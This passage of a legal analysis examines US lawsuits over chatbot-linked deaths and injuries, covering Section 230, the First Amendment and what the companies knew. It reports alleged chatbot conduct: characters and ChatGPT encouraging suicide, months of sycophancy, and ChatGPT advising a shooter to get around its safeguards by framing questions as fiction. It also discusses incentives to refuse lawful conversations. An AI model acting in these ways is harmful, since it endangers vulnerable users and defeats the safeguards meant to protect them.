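If a character's definition says it is jealous of the user's friends, and the character tells a teenager to stop seeing them, the company can say that the stranger who wrote the definition supplied the harmful idea. The family can answer that the scammers in *Bouck* supplied the idea too. If the definition doesn't mention jealousy, the company would have no third party to blame for the idea. Lawyers should also check whether the teenager wrote any of the words that appear under the character's name, because Character.AI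 has let users edit a character's messages.

### Design claims

A family can also avoid Section 230 immunity with a claim that doesn't treat the company as a publisher. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents alleged that many users believed they would earn a reward for recording 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew this.

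The Ninth Circuit held that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product. Snap could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anything a user posted. Snap's defense also failed the third part of the *Barnes* test, because Snap had made the filter and the reward system itself.

However, courts examine what a claim alleges, even when plaintiffs label it a "design" claim. On the day he decided *Bouck*, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (N.D. Cal. 2026), which arose from the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that its AI had written them. Seeborg found that the scammers alone had created the fraud and that Meta had given them neutral tools.

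A Delaware court went further in October 2025, barring every claim over abusive material that a man had created, including claims for design defect and failure to warn, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*. Google won a similar argument in 2026 against plaintiffs who accused it of falsely advertising its app store as safe while the store carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge found the claims barred but let the plaintiffs amend them.

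In all three cases, someone outside the company made the harmful content. Most chatbot suits involve no such person, so these rulings threaten families' claims less than they appear to. If a judge decided that a chatbot's replies come from its users or its training data, the rulings would matter more, and claims about sycophancy would be at risk.

Other courts have let design claims continue even where users wrote most of the content. In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in a suit over Instagram features that allegedly harm children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that after the K.G.M. verdict in Los Angeles, Meta argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content, not the platform. The companies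 failed to overturn that verdict.

Claims that OpenAI should have warned someone about a dangerous user raise a different problem, because the alarming messages often came from the user. But a company can warn a victim without publishing or removing anything. The Ninth Circuit relied on that reasoning in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) when it let a woman sue a networking site that allegedly knew two men were using it to find victims. The decision should help the Tumbler Ridge families and the woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe.

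Her complaint that OpenAI restored her stalker's account is more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, because courts often treat a social network's decisions about accounts as publishing. Crowell & Moring also cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its Section 230 immunity when it used AI to moderate content. OpenAI could rely on both points, but a ChatGPT ban differs from an X ban in that it mainly stops a person from using a tool rather than from publishing.

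### Who has raised the defense

As of October 15, 2025, no company had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot injury cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). OpenAI invoked it the next month in its answer to the Raines' complaint, according to an NBC News article reposted by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Invoking it doesn't show much confidence in the defense, because defendants usually list every defense they might need in an answer and can lose any they leave out.

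Character Technologies did not raise a Section 230 defense in *Garcia*. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, told Fortune (2025) that he took this as a sign that some AI companies doubt the defense would work. The company may also have preferred its First Amendment argument.

Google has used the Section 230 defense selectively. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the activist Robby Starbuck sued the company for defamation over false statements by its AI tools. Google's motion to dismiss raised arguments about damages, publication and its state of mind, but not Section 230. A Delaware judge rejected all three arguments in July 2026 (Adams, 2026). Google does rely on Section 230 in cases about apps made by others, which suggests that its lawyers see a difference between those apps and its own AI tools. It could still raise the defense against Starbuck later.

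OpenAI may not have used the defense in its September 2026 motion in the Florida State University case, since Law360's short summary of the motion doesn't mention it. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned their photos into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230. A user supplied the original photos, but the alleged illegality lies in Grok's changes to them.

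As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own replies in a death or injury case. In August, Crowell & Moring described the wider question of generative AI output as one of first impression. Lawyers who follow the issue mostly expect the defense to fail. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls its success in the coordinated ChatGPT cases "highly unlikely", and Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the motion-to-dismiss stage when AI tools allegedly contributed to the content. Both assessments rest largely on cases about social media and advertising.

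The defense has also become less useful for ending a federal case early. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 protection. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes the decision for exposing online services to long and expensive lawsuits. Under the decision, a family suing a chatbot company can proceed with discovery of the server log while the company waits to appeal.

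A trial judge can still allow an early appeal, as one did in suits against Google, Meta and Apple over casino-style apps. According to EPIC, a privacy group supporting the plaintiffs, that judge held that processing payments for the apps is not publishing. Google (2026) argues in its appeal brief that the payments are publishing activity and that the Ninth Circuit's neutral-tools cases protect them. A broad ruling for Google would strengthen chatbot companies' neutral-tool argument, but they would still have to show that someone else wrote the chatbots' replies.

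Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have excluded generative AI from Section 230's protection, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Courts give little weight to arguments based on unpassed bills, because Congress can fail to pass a bill for many reasons, including a belief that it is unnecessary. This would weaken a company's argument that nobody would have proposed the bill if the law already excluded AI.

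## The First Amendment defense

A company that can't blame anyone else for a chatbot's reply may argue that the First Amendment protects the reply. The amendment restricts only the government, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) courts have treated an award of damages under state law as government action. OpenAI can therefore raise the defense against a family, as it did in its answer in *Raine*. The same answer describes ChatGPT as a product offered "as is", with no promise of accuracy, as Stanger and Schneier point out in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026).

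To win on this ground, a company has to show that the chatbot's output is speech, that the company or its users have a right in that speech, and that the right prevents a jury from awarding damages for this kind of harm. People on both sides often argue for one of these points and assume the others.

### Whether the output is speech

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It reasoned that games communicate ideas, as books do, and that the basic principles of free speech don't change when a new medium appears. A chatbot's replies also communicate ideas, in ordinary sentences. Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that "the medium makes no difference," as quoted by Courthouse News.

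Supporters of protection also warn about what governments could do without it. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that a state could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Bambauer asks whether a state could ban output critical of its governor. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) likewise would rather treat AI output as speech than let officials decide what a model may write.

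The main objection to this defense is that nobody chose the words in a chatbot's reply, unlike the dialogue in a video game, which a person wrote. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation". Stanger and Schneier argue that the First Amendment protects expressive choices and rests on the assumption that a speaker can be persuaded, shamed or jailed.

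The example of the governor is a good reason to limit what legislatures can do, but it doesn't show that every reply is protected. Under *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the government generally can't single out disfavored views even within a category of speech it may ban. A judge could strike down the ban on criticism and still allow damages for a reply that urged a teenager to die. On the other hand, if words that nobody chose didn't count as speech, a state could censor a chatbot's summary of the news. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the First Amendment may cover some AI output but not all of it.

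### Whose right it is

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company must rely on its own or on its users'.

The company can argue that it speaks through the model, because its employees choose the training data, write the instructions and decide what the model should refuse. According to Stanger and Schneier, xAI told a federal court in Colorado in 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is expressive. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform expresses itself when it applies its editorial standards to other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but she questioned whether that would hold if the platform's owners handed those decisions to an AI tool.

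Defending a chatbot's output as the company's own speech is awkward in a death case, because the more the company proves that its employees chose what the chatbot expressed, the easier it is to blame them for the death. OpenAI is unlikely to want to argue that it intended the replies Adam Raine read in the last week of his life. It could argue that it chose only ChatGPT's general values, but then a particular reply looks much less like the company's own message.

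Relying on users' rights avoids that problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read the material had First Amendment rights, even if the foreign senders did not. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) argues that a chatbot's user is in the same position, and that courts should consider the reader's rights before the machine's legal status.

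It is strange to use a listener's right against the listener's own family, but Character.AI argued that other users would lose something if Megan Garcia won. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, stresses that she wanted a court order that would fundamentally change the service. Character.AI's argument is weaker when a family asks only for money, because other users then lose only what the company decides to remove afterwards.

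A right to receive words could also be too broad. Dobson Santiago cites the law professor Genevieve Lakier's warning that companies use the First Amendment to escape ordinary consumer protection, and proposes that the right should cover ideas but not how a product is built. Dobson Santiago admits that this distinction is hardest to make in the cases where it matters most, because a chatbot's design and content often overlap.

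The Supreme Court has long let states keep sexual material from minors even when adults have a right to it, so a companion chatbot's sexual messages to a 14-year-old are probably the easiest output to exclude from First Amendment protection. In *Brown*, the Court refused to extend that exception to violence, and nobody has established one for messages about suicide.

### What Garcia decided

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated who holds the First Amendment right and whether there was any speech as separate questions.

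Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men in challenging a law against selling them beer. In a footnote citing a case about a talking cat's rights, she added that the chatbot itself is not a "person".

Conway then considered whether the output was speech. The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters to characters in video games and to people on social media. She wrote that the answer depends on *how* a chatbot resembles those media, and that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She agreed with them that the test Garcia proposed, which looks for an intention to convey a message, comes from cases about conduct such as flag burning. But she reasoned that speech also has to be expressive, and she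 found Barrett's doubts about AI instructive. She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

Conway left open whether the output of Character Technologies' language models is speech, and the company was free to try again with evidence about how its model works and what its employees chose. People often overstate her ruling. Courthouse News, for example, reported that she said the models "are not speech". She also didn't decide whether the company has rights of its own as a speaker, or whether First Amendment protection would defeat Garcia's claims if the output is speech. She had no need to apply the incitement test.

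The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal, arguing that Conway had broken with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. No appeals court reviewed her order, and it does not bind other judges.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia the same week, also did not resolve whether ChatGPT's output is speech. Dobson Santiago explains that the judge applied ordinary defamation law, including the constitutional rule that a public figure must prove actual malice, without deciding that question. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

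A Florida federal court may rule next on this defense. In the Florida State University shooting case, a widow has argued that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Rulings on social media also offer some guidance. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a California judge described personalized feeds for minors as a "mirror" of their interests, not free speech. *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (Techdirt, 2026) strongly criticizes what appears to be the same decision. Families could argue that a sycophantic chatbot is also a mirror, since it returns the user's own beliefs. But companies will argue that a chatbot has a stronger claim to protection than a feed because it writes new sentences, while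 a feed only arranges other people's posts.

### The Osbourne cases and the incitement test

Even if the output is protected speech, the company must show that this protection defeats the claim. Its best precedents are suits over deaths blamed on entertainment. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes Character.AI's lawyer citing Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" in the motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

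Two families sued over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution." In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself while listening to Osbourne's music claimed that it had led him to do so. A California appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, which had come before any discovery. In *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), a Georgia couple claimed that the song contained a hidden message. The federal judge thought a subliminal message would deserve little or no First Amendment protection, because listeners can't knowingly accept or reject it. But the judge found no such message and ruled for Osbourne.

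Both courts used the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Under that test, the government can punish someone for advocating illegal action only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to do so. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court applied it to a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later". The Court found that he was speaking to nobody in particular and that "later" was not imminent.

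The *McCollum* court adapted the test to suicide, which is not a crime in California. It asked whether Osbourne had meant his music to bring about listeners' imminent suicide and whether the music was likely to do so. He had recorded the songs years earlier for anyone who wanted to buy them.

Families suing over chatbots would almost always lose under this test, mainly because they would have to prove intent. A chatbot's reply can urge a user to act immediately, but probably no employee intended it to. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* concludes that protecting chatbot output would probably defeat most injury claims that can't meet the test.

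However, the lack of a human speaker also weakens the company's claim to protection. *Brandenburg* requires intent so that people can argue passionately without being punished for what a listener does. If nobody intended anything by a reply, there may be no speaker who needs that protection, though readers may still need it.

The *McCollum* court also gave families a possible argument when it had to distinguish *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). In *Weirum*, a Los Angeles radio station sent teenagers racing across the city to find a disc jockey and win a prize. Two of them forced a motorist off the road, and he died. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defense with little discussion. The *McCollum* court pointed out that Osbourne, unlike the station, had not urged anyone on in real time or interacted with particular listeners.

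A chatbot does both, and Judge Schulman must follow both decisions in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. This argument is probably the families' best answer to the Osbourne cases in California. OpenAI can reply that people ran the radio contest and knew what they were telling teenagers to do, whereas no OpenAI employee took part in the chats.

### When words have lost protection

The First Amendment has other exceptions besides incitement. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech "doesn't mean it's not also incitement or threats or sexual exploitation". Three cases show how courts have dealt with words that helped or pushed someone to kill.

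*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers. A man followed it when he murdered three people in Maryland, and their relatives sued the publisher for aiding him. A federal appeals court let the suit continue even though he had bought the book more than a year before the murders. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, which a chatbot company is unlikely to do.

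*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) involved a Minnesota nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged two people to kill themselves. State law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging because they covered too much protected speech, including general discussion of suicide. It upheld the ban on assisting, which can include giving a particular person the information needed to carry out the act, and sent the case back to be decided under that ban.

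Franks is right that some states criminalize telling someone to commit suicide, but the Minnesota ruling shows that such a law may not survive a First Amendment challenge. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, but OpenAI could cite it against claims based on California's statute, which also covers encouragement. The ruling fits an allegation that ChatGPT gave dangerous information better than an allegation that it romanticized death.

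In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts' highest court rejected Michelle Carter's First Amendment defense. It held that the state could punish her for recklessly pressuring a vulnerable person into suicide, which it distinguished from supporting a dying person's considered decision to die. The court treated her words as part of the crime of manslaughter. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because her words were the crime. The Minnesota court had rejected a similar argument because suicide is legal in that state.

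| Case | Who received the words | What the speaker knew or meant | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McCollum* and *Waller* | Anyone who bought the music | Nothing about the listener | Recorded years earlier | Protected |
| *Rice* | Anyone who bought the book | Conceded that criminals would use it | Over a year before the murders | Not protected |
| *Melchert-Dinkel* | Two people he met online | Knew that both were suicidal | During private chats | Encouragement protected, assistance not |
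| *Carter* | Her boyfriend | Knew he was trying to die | During the attempt | Not protected |

### Which group a transcript resembles

Suppose Marco tells a chatbot that he hates his neighbor and asks why feuds turn violent. If the chatbot explains the psychology, its answer is much like a passage in a book. If it adds that men like the neighbor only learn from a beating, it is endorsing violence, as a song or novel might. Marco then writes that he has attacked the man before and is standing outside his door, and the chatbot tells him to go in. If a friend had sent Marco that reply, a court could well call it incitement.

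The last reply differs from the first in several ways, but both are addressed to one person, as every chatbot reply is. If a private audience were enough to remove First Amendment protection, even a chatbot's soup recipe would be unprotected. The private audience matters in combination with what the user has disclosed. A songwriter can't know which listener is in danger, but the earlier messages in a transcript may make it obvious that the user is. Those messages don't show that any person knew, however, whereas the speakers in *Melchert-Dinkel* and *Carter* were people who knew the listener was in danger.

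Encouragement is sometimes hard to identify. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave the gunman neutral information in response to questions that didn't obviously suggest murder. If the full transcript bears this out, the replies are more like an encyclopedia than like Carter's texts. Martin reports that the widow's suit also alleges OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate. That allegation is easier to defend against a free-speech argument, because OpenAI could have sent an alert without changing the replies.

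The last exchange in *Garcia*, as the complaint quotes it, is harder to classify. Sewell Setzer asked what would happen if he could "come home right now", and the character asked him to do so. The message was addressed to him and came moments before he fatally injured himself, but it encouraged suicide only if "home" meant death, which no one could tell from those two lines. His mother would have needed earlier messages to show that the word had taken on that meaning, and the company could have answered that the character was continuing a romance.

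The timestamps in the server log matter for imminence. The *Raine* complaint describes replies from Adam's last days that come closer to *Carter* than anything Osbourne recorded. But many families mainly allege that months of flattery or shared despair wore a person down. The incitement test fits those claims poorly because gradual influence isn't imminent, even if it does more harm than a single terrible reply.

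### What liability could do to lawful conversations

The law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that juries should make these judgments. He told Bloomberg Government that emotional manipulation isn't unique to chatbots, because great literature manipulates people too. *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and he would not let a jury decide that this was unreasonable. He also objects to liability based on harm that "almost always" involves only a tiny fraction of the audience. Eric Goldman writes in Daily Journal that publishing a book about suicide is protected, so conversations like Adam's might be too if generative AI output qualifies for protection.

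This concern is serious because a company has more to lose by answering than by refusing. If a chatbot helps a thousand students understand Sylvia Plath's poems and one conversation ends in a lawsuit, the company pays for the lawsuit and earns almost nothing from the other thousand. Refusing to discuss the subject costs the company little, since no one sues over a refusal and the user may never learn what a useful answer would have contained.

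But Volokh's example is easier than most of the cases. Shakespeare didn't know his reader, and he couldn't change the play after learning that the reader had a plan. A rule against encouraging someone who has just disclosed a plan wouldn't restrict *Romeo and Juliet* or nearly all other discussion of suicide. Stanger and Schneier want a much broader rule, making companies liable for an automated system's output unless a human adopts it. Unless courts also required a defect or carelessness, a company could be liable under that rule for harm that followed an accurate and careful answer.

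Families can also bring claims that don't depend on what the chatbot said. In the California state court litigation over social media, Judge Kuhl ruled in 2023 that the First Amendment did not bar the plaintiffs' negligence claims. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states suing OpenAI mainly object to what it told the public about safety. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. These claims pose less risk to lawful conversations, but they rely less on the transcript.

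Courts could require proof of more than carelessness in claims about the replies themselves. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a stalking case, the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone for a threat unless the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would find it threatening. The Court wanted to keep people from silencing themselves for fear of a mistake. A judge could similarly allow damages for a chatbot's encouragement only if people at the company knew of a serious risk of such replies and ignored it. That would protect a company that made an honest mistake, but a family would need internal company evidence, because a transcript doesn't show what people at the company knew.

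## What the companies knew

Suppose a guest drowns in a hotel pool. The managers knew that people sometimes drown, the lifeguard had seen this guest struggling, and a maintenance worker had noticed that the emergency alarm failed whenever the pump was running. Each piece of knowledge will matter in the lawsuit for a different reason.

A chatbot company can know that its product carries a risk, that one user is in danger, or that a safeguard fails. Knowledge of the general risk mainly supports a failure to warn claim, though it also helps a negligence claim by making the harm foreseeable. Knowledge about one user supports a claim that the company should have stepped in, for example if it had flagged the account of a user who later attacked someone. OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the Florida State University gunman's plans, Law360 reported. That could be true even if OpenAI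 knew that ChatGPT sometimes encourages violence.

A company's knowledge that its safeguard fails is often the most damaging kind, because it undercuts the defense that the company took precautions. For example, a crisis message makes a company look careful, but not if its engineers knew that the message stops appearing after two hours.

Families don't have to prove that the company knew of the danger in a strict liability design claim. For negligence, they usually plead that the company either knew or should have known. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, the suit by the Florida pastor who had a pulmonary embolism, Tech Justice Law writes that OpenAI "knew, or should have known" of the risks to people who relied on ChatGPT for medical information. The pastor's lawyers need evidence of what somebody at OpenAI thought to prove that it knew, but they can prove that it should have known by showing that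 a reasonable company would have found out.

### What California requires for punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. To win them in California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes intent to injure, which plaintiffs in these cases are unlikely to prove. It also includes "despicable conduct" by someone who willfully and consciously disregards the safety of others.

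A company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or approved the conduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as someone with substantial discretion over decisions that determine corporate policy. A contractor who ignored an alarming chat would not qualify, but the head of a safety department might.

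This requirement explains why the complaints focus so heavily on Sam Altman. In *Raine*, Edelson PC alleges that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangers in GPT-4o. His rank would satisfy the requirement, but the family would still have to prove that he understood the danger. The San Francisco Focal quotes Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, calling the companies' choices "deliberate design decisions", but a company can deliberately make a chatbot warm without consciously accepting that its warmth could kill someone.

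*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) is an example of a case with strong evidence that a company knew its product was dangerous. A Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and managers had gone ahead with the car even though cheap fixes were available. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced amount.

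The same court refused punitive damages to Gray's family because California generally doesn't allow them in a wrongful death claim. Families suing OpenAI therefore need a survival action to get punitive damages, and for that the estate generally has to show that the user suffered some loss before dying.

### The moderation flags in *Raine*

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's software analyzed every message and image Adam Raine sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 had moderation scores above 50%, and 23 had scores above 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

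Of the 377 flagged messages, 196, slightly more than half, scored 50% or less. The lawyers don't give the score at which the software flags a message, so the total is hard to interpret. The 23 messages that scored above 90% are better evidence, but even these scores aren't necessarily probabilities, since OpenAI has warned developers in its documentation against reading them that way.

The lawyers also don't explain how they got the scores. They included the same figures in their first complaint, before any discovery. OpenAI lets developers use its moderation tool for free, so someone working for the family could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If so, the figures show what the tool can detect but not what OpenAI's systems recorded while he was alive. A newer version of the tool might also score the same messages differently. The server log should show what scores, if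 any, OpenAI's systems recorded at the time.

Edelson PC cites an OpenAI claim that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a weak measure here because so few messages contain such content. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so software that never flagged anything would be right on about 99.95% of messages and still miss every person in danger. Better measures are how many dangerous messages the tool catches and how many of its flags are wrong.

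According to the complaint, OpenAI's software scored Adam's last image 0% for self-harm even though it showed preparations for his suicide. The family can use this to argue that the safeguard failed. OpenAI can respond that its software gave no warning at the most important moment, but Adam had allegedly been sending alarming messages for months, which would weaken that response.

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post saying that its software sometimes failed to block content because it rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI also said that it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It did not address Adam's scores in either statement.

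### Whether an unread score counts as corporate knowledge

California law treats a company as knowing what its agents know and should have told it. Software can't be an agent, so this rule doesn't cover a software-generated score that no person read.

*United States v. Wilson* (2021), a case about police searches, gives companies some support. Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known illegal images, and no Google employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed a warrant to open the attachments, partly because he learned more by looking at the images than Google had learned from the match. The court treated an automated match as different from a person seeing the file, though it was not deciding what a company knows in a negligence claim.

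However, if OpenAI had hired people to read Adam's messages and they had marked 23 of them as almost certainly about self-harm, nobody would doubt that the company had been told. A company shouldn't be treated as knowing less because it used software to do the same work.

California's slip-and-fall law offers a better approach. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer slipped on a puddle of milk, and nobody could prove how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that if a store hasn't inspected the floor within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that the puddle was there long enough for staff to find it. The customer didn't have to show that an employee had seen the milk. A family could argue that OpenAI should have looked at its own scores.

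This argument depends on what a reasonable company could have reviewed. If 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and one reviewer could assess 100 conversations a day, OpenAI would need 2,400 reviewers working five days a week to read one conversation from each person. False alarms could increase that number several times over. But OpenAI could start with users who repeatedly score above 90%, and a jury might think it unreasonable to have no system for reviewing their conversations.

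Law360 reports that people at other companies allegedly review millions of ChatGPT conversations, which might also help families. If OpenAI can pay people to read chats for other purposes, it will struggle to argue that it could not have reviewed dangerous ones. But people who read chats to improve a model may not be looking for danger, and may never have seen Adam's chats.

A score that nobody read probably supports an argument that the company should have known, but it seldom proves malice. Families seeking punitive damages would do better to find out who decided that nobody would read the high scores. A memo in which a senior manager acknowledged that the flagged users might die and then chose not to review their chats would be far stronger evidence than the scores.

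### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about what a company knew can look more substantial than it is, because complaints mix sources of very different quality.

| Source | What there is so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents produced in discovery | Almost nothing public from the chatbot death cases | Protective orders keep most of it private |
| Company publications | OpenAI's rules, test results and estimates about users | The company chose what to publish and when |
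| Testimony and statements in other cases | OpenAI's account of its safeguards in the copyright litigation, and its president's diary | Mostly about other subjects |
| Press reports | Accounts of how quickly OpenAI tested GPT-4o | Often anonymous, and usually hearsay |
| Allegations "on information and belief" | OpenAI's internal data supposedly showed a rise in mental health crises | Not evidence |

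A lawyer who pleads something "on information and belief" believes it is true but has no direct knowledge of it. This is a normal and honest way to begin a case, because the company has most of the records. The *Raine* lawyers use the phrase in one of their most serious allegations, that OpenAI's own reports and tests showed a sharp rise in conversations involving self-harm, psychosis and other crises after the company changed its rules in May 2024. If discovery produces those reports, they could be the most important documents in the case.

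An allegation can also appear in several complaints without gaining any support. Lawyers in *Winters* used almost exactly the same words as Edelson PC did in *Raine* to accuse unnamed OpenAI employees of approving "compressed safety testing." Even if twenty suits make the allegation, they may all rely on one news report.

Testimony from other cases can be useful but needs care. Edelson PC cites a 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation, at which OpenAI described how it trains models to refuse certain requests. The lawyers argue that a company able to block song lyrics could have stopped Adam's conversations. But in their example, ChatGPT declines to reproduce a book, and the user could go on chatting. The example shows that OpenAI could train firm refusals, which is enough for a claim about dangerous information, but not that it had a tool for ending conversations.

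### Why so little discovery is public

In their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, the lawyers who asked for coordination predicted discovery of "terabytes" of electronic data. Almost none of it has become public. The 2026 stay delayed discovery disputes, protective orders cover much of what companies produce, and the January 2026 settlements ended the family cases against Character.AI and Google before a jury could see internal documents at trial.

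Judge Corley's December ruling in the Tumbler Ridge cases, the main unsealing order since August 2026, covers the shooter's chats but not OpenAI's internal messages about her. If the families later attach internal emails to an important motion, OpenAI may again have to give specific, compelling reasons to keep them secret. The Canadian Press reports that it failed to do so for the chats. Documents that are never filed in court will remain private.

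The chats could still contain evidence about what OpenAI knew. The Canadian Press summarizes a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fictional. The Raines made a similar allegation in their August 2025 complaint. If the exchanges with the shooter happened after that, the families can argue that the complaint had already put OpenAI on notice of the weakness, even though a complaint doesn't prove its allegations.

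### The changes to OpenAI's self-harm rules

OpenAI published its rules for ChatGPT, so families don't have to wait for discovery to show how the rules changed. Edelson PC says the changes removed a protection that OpenAI knew was important, and the rules support part of that account.

Edelson PC treats the July 2022 refusal rule as an absolute ban on discussing suicide. But the guidelines also include the line "you should still take on a task", which suggests that OpenAI wrote them for the people who prepared example answers for training. They show what OpenAI wanted the model to learn, but the model may have behaved differently.

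Under the May 2024 rules, ChatGPT was supposed to stay in conversations about suicide while encouraging users to seek support and providing crisis resources where appropriate. Edelson PC says it was impossible to follow the instruction to stay along with a rule against enabling self-harm. But the two may be compatible, since crisis line volunteers also stay in the conversation while refusing to help callers die. The family's stronger argument is that OpenAI gave the model a difficult job without having shown that it could do it.

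In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content but still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling it. Telling a jury that OpenAI had simply lifted the ban would therefore be misleading. In the new version of its rules, OpenAI also warned that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", and gave self-harm instructions as an example. This is good evidence that someone at OpenAI had considered the general risk two months before Adam died.

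OpenAI gave a different account in an August 2025 post, saying that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. If that is right, ChatGPT had moved away from flat refusals more than a year before the May 2024 rules, and those rules partly described existing practice. Training records and old versions of the model could show which account is correct.

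The rules don't include OpenAI's reason for changing them. Edelson PC says OpenAI wanted people to spend more time with ChatGPT. OpenAI might answer that a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. There could be both an email about keeping users engaged, which would support the family, and advice from a psychologist, which would support the company.

### How long OpenAI tested GPT-4o

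Edelson PC alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, one day before Google presented its new Gemini model, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a week. The lawyers cite reports for the one-week figure and quote an employee as saying that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

The Washington Post reported the dispute in July 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the schedule was "squeezed". The two sides may agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough.

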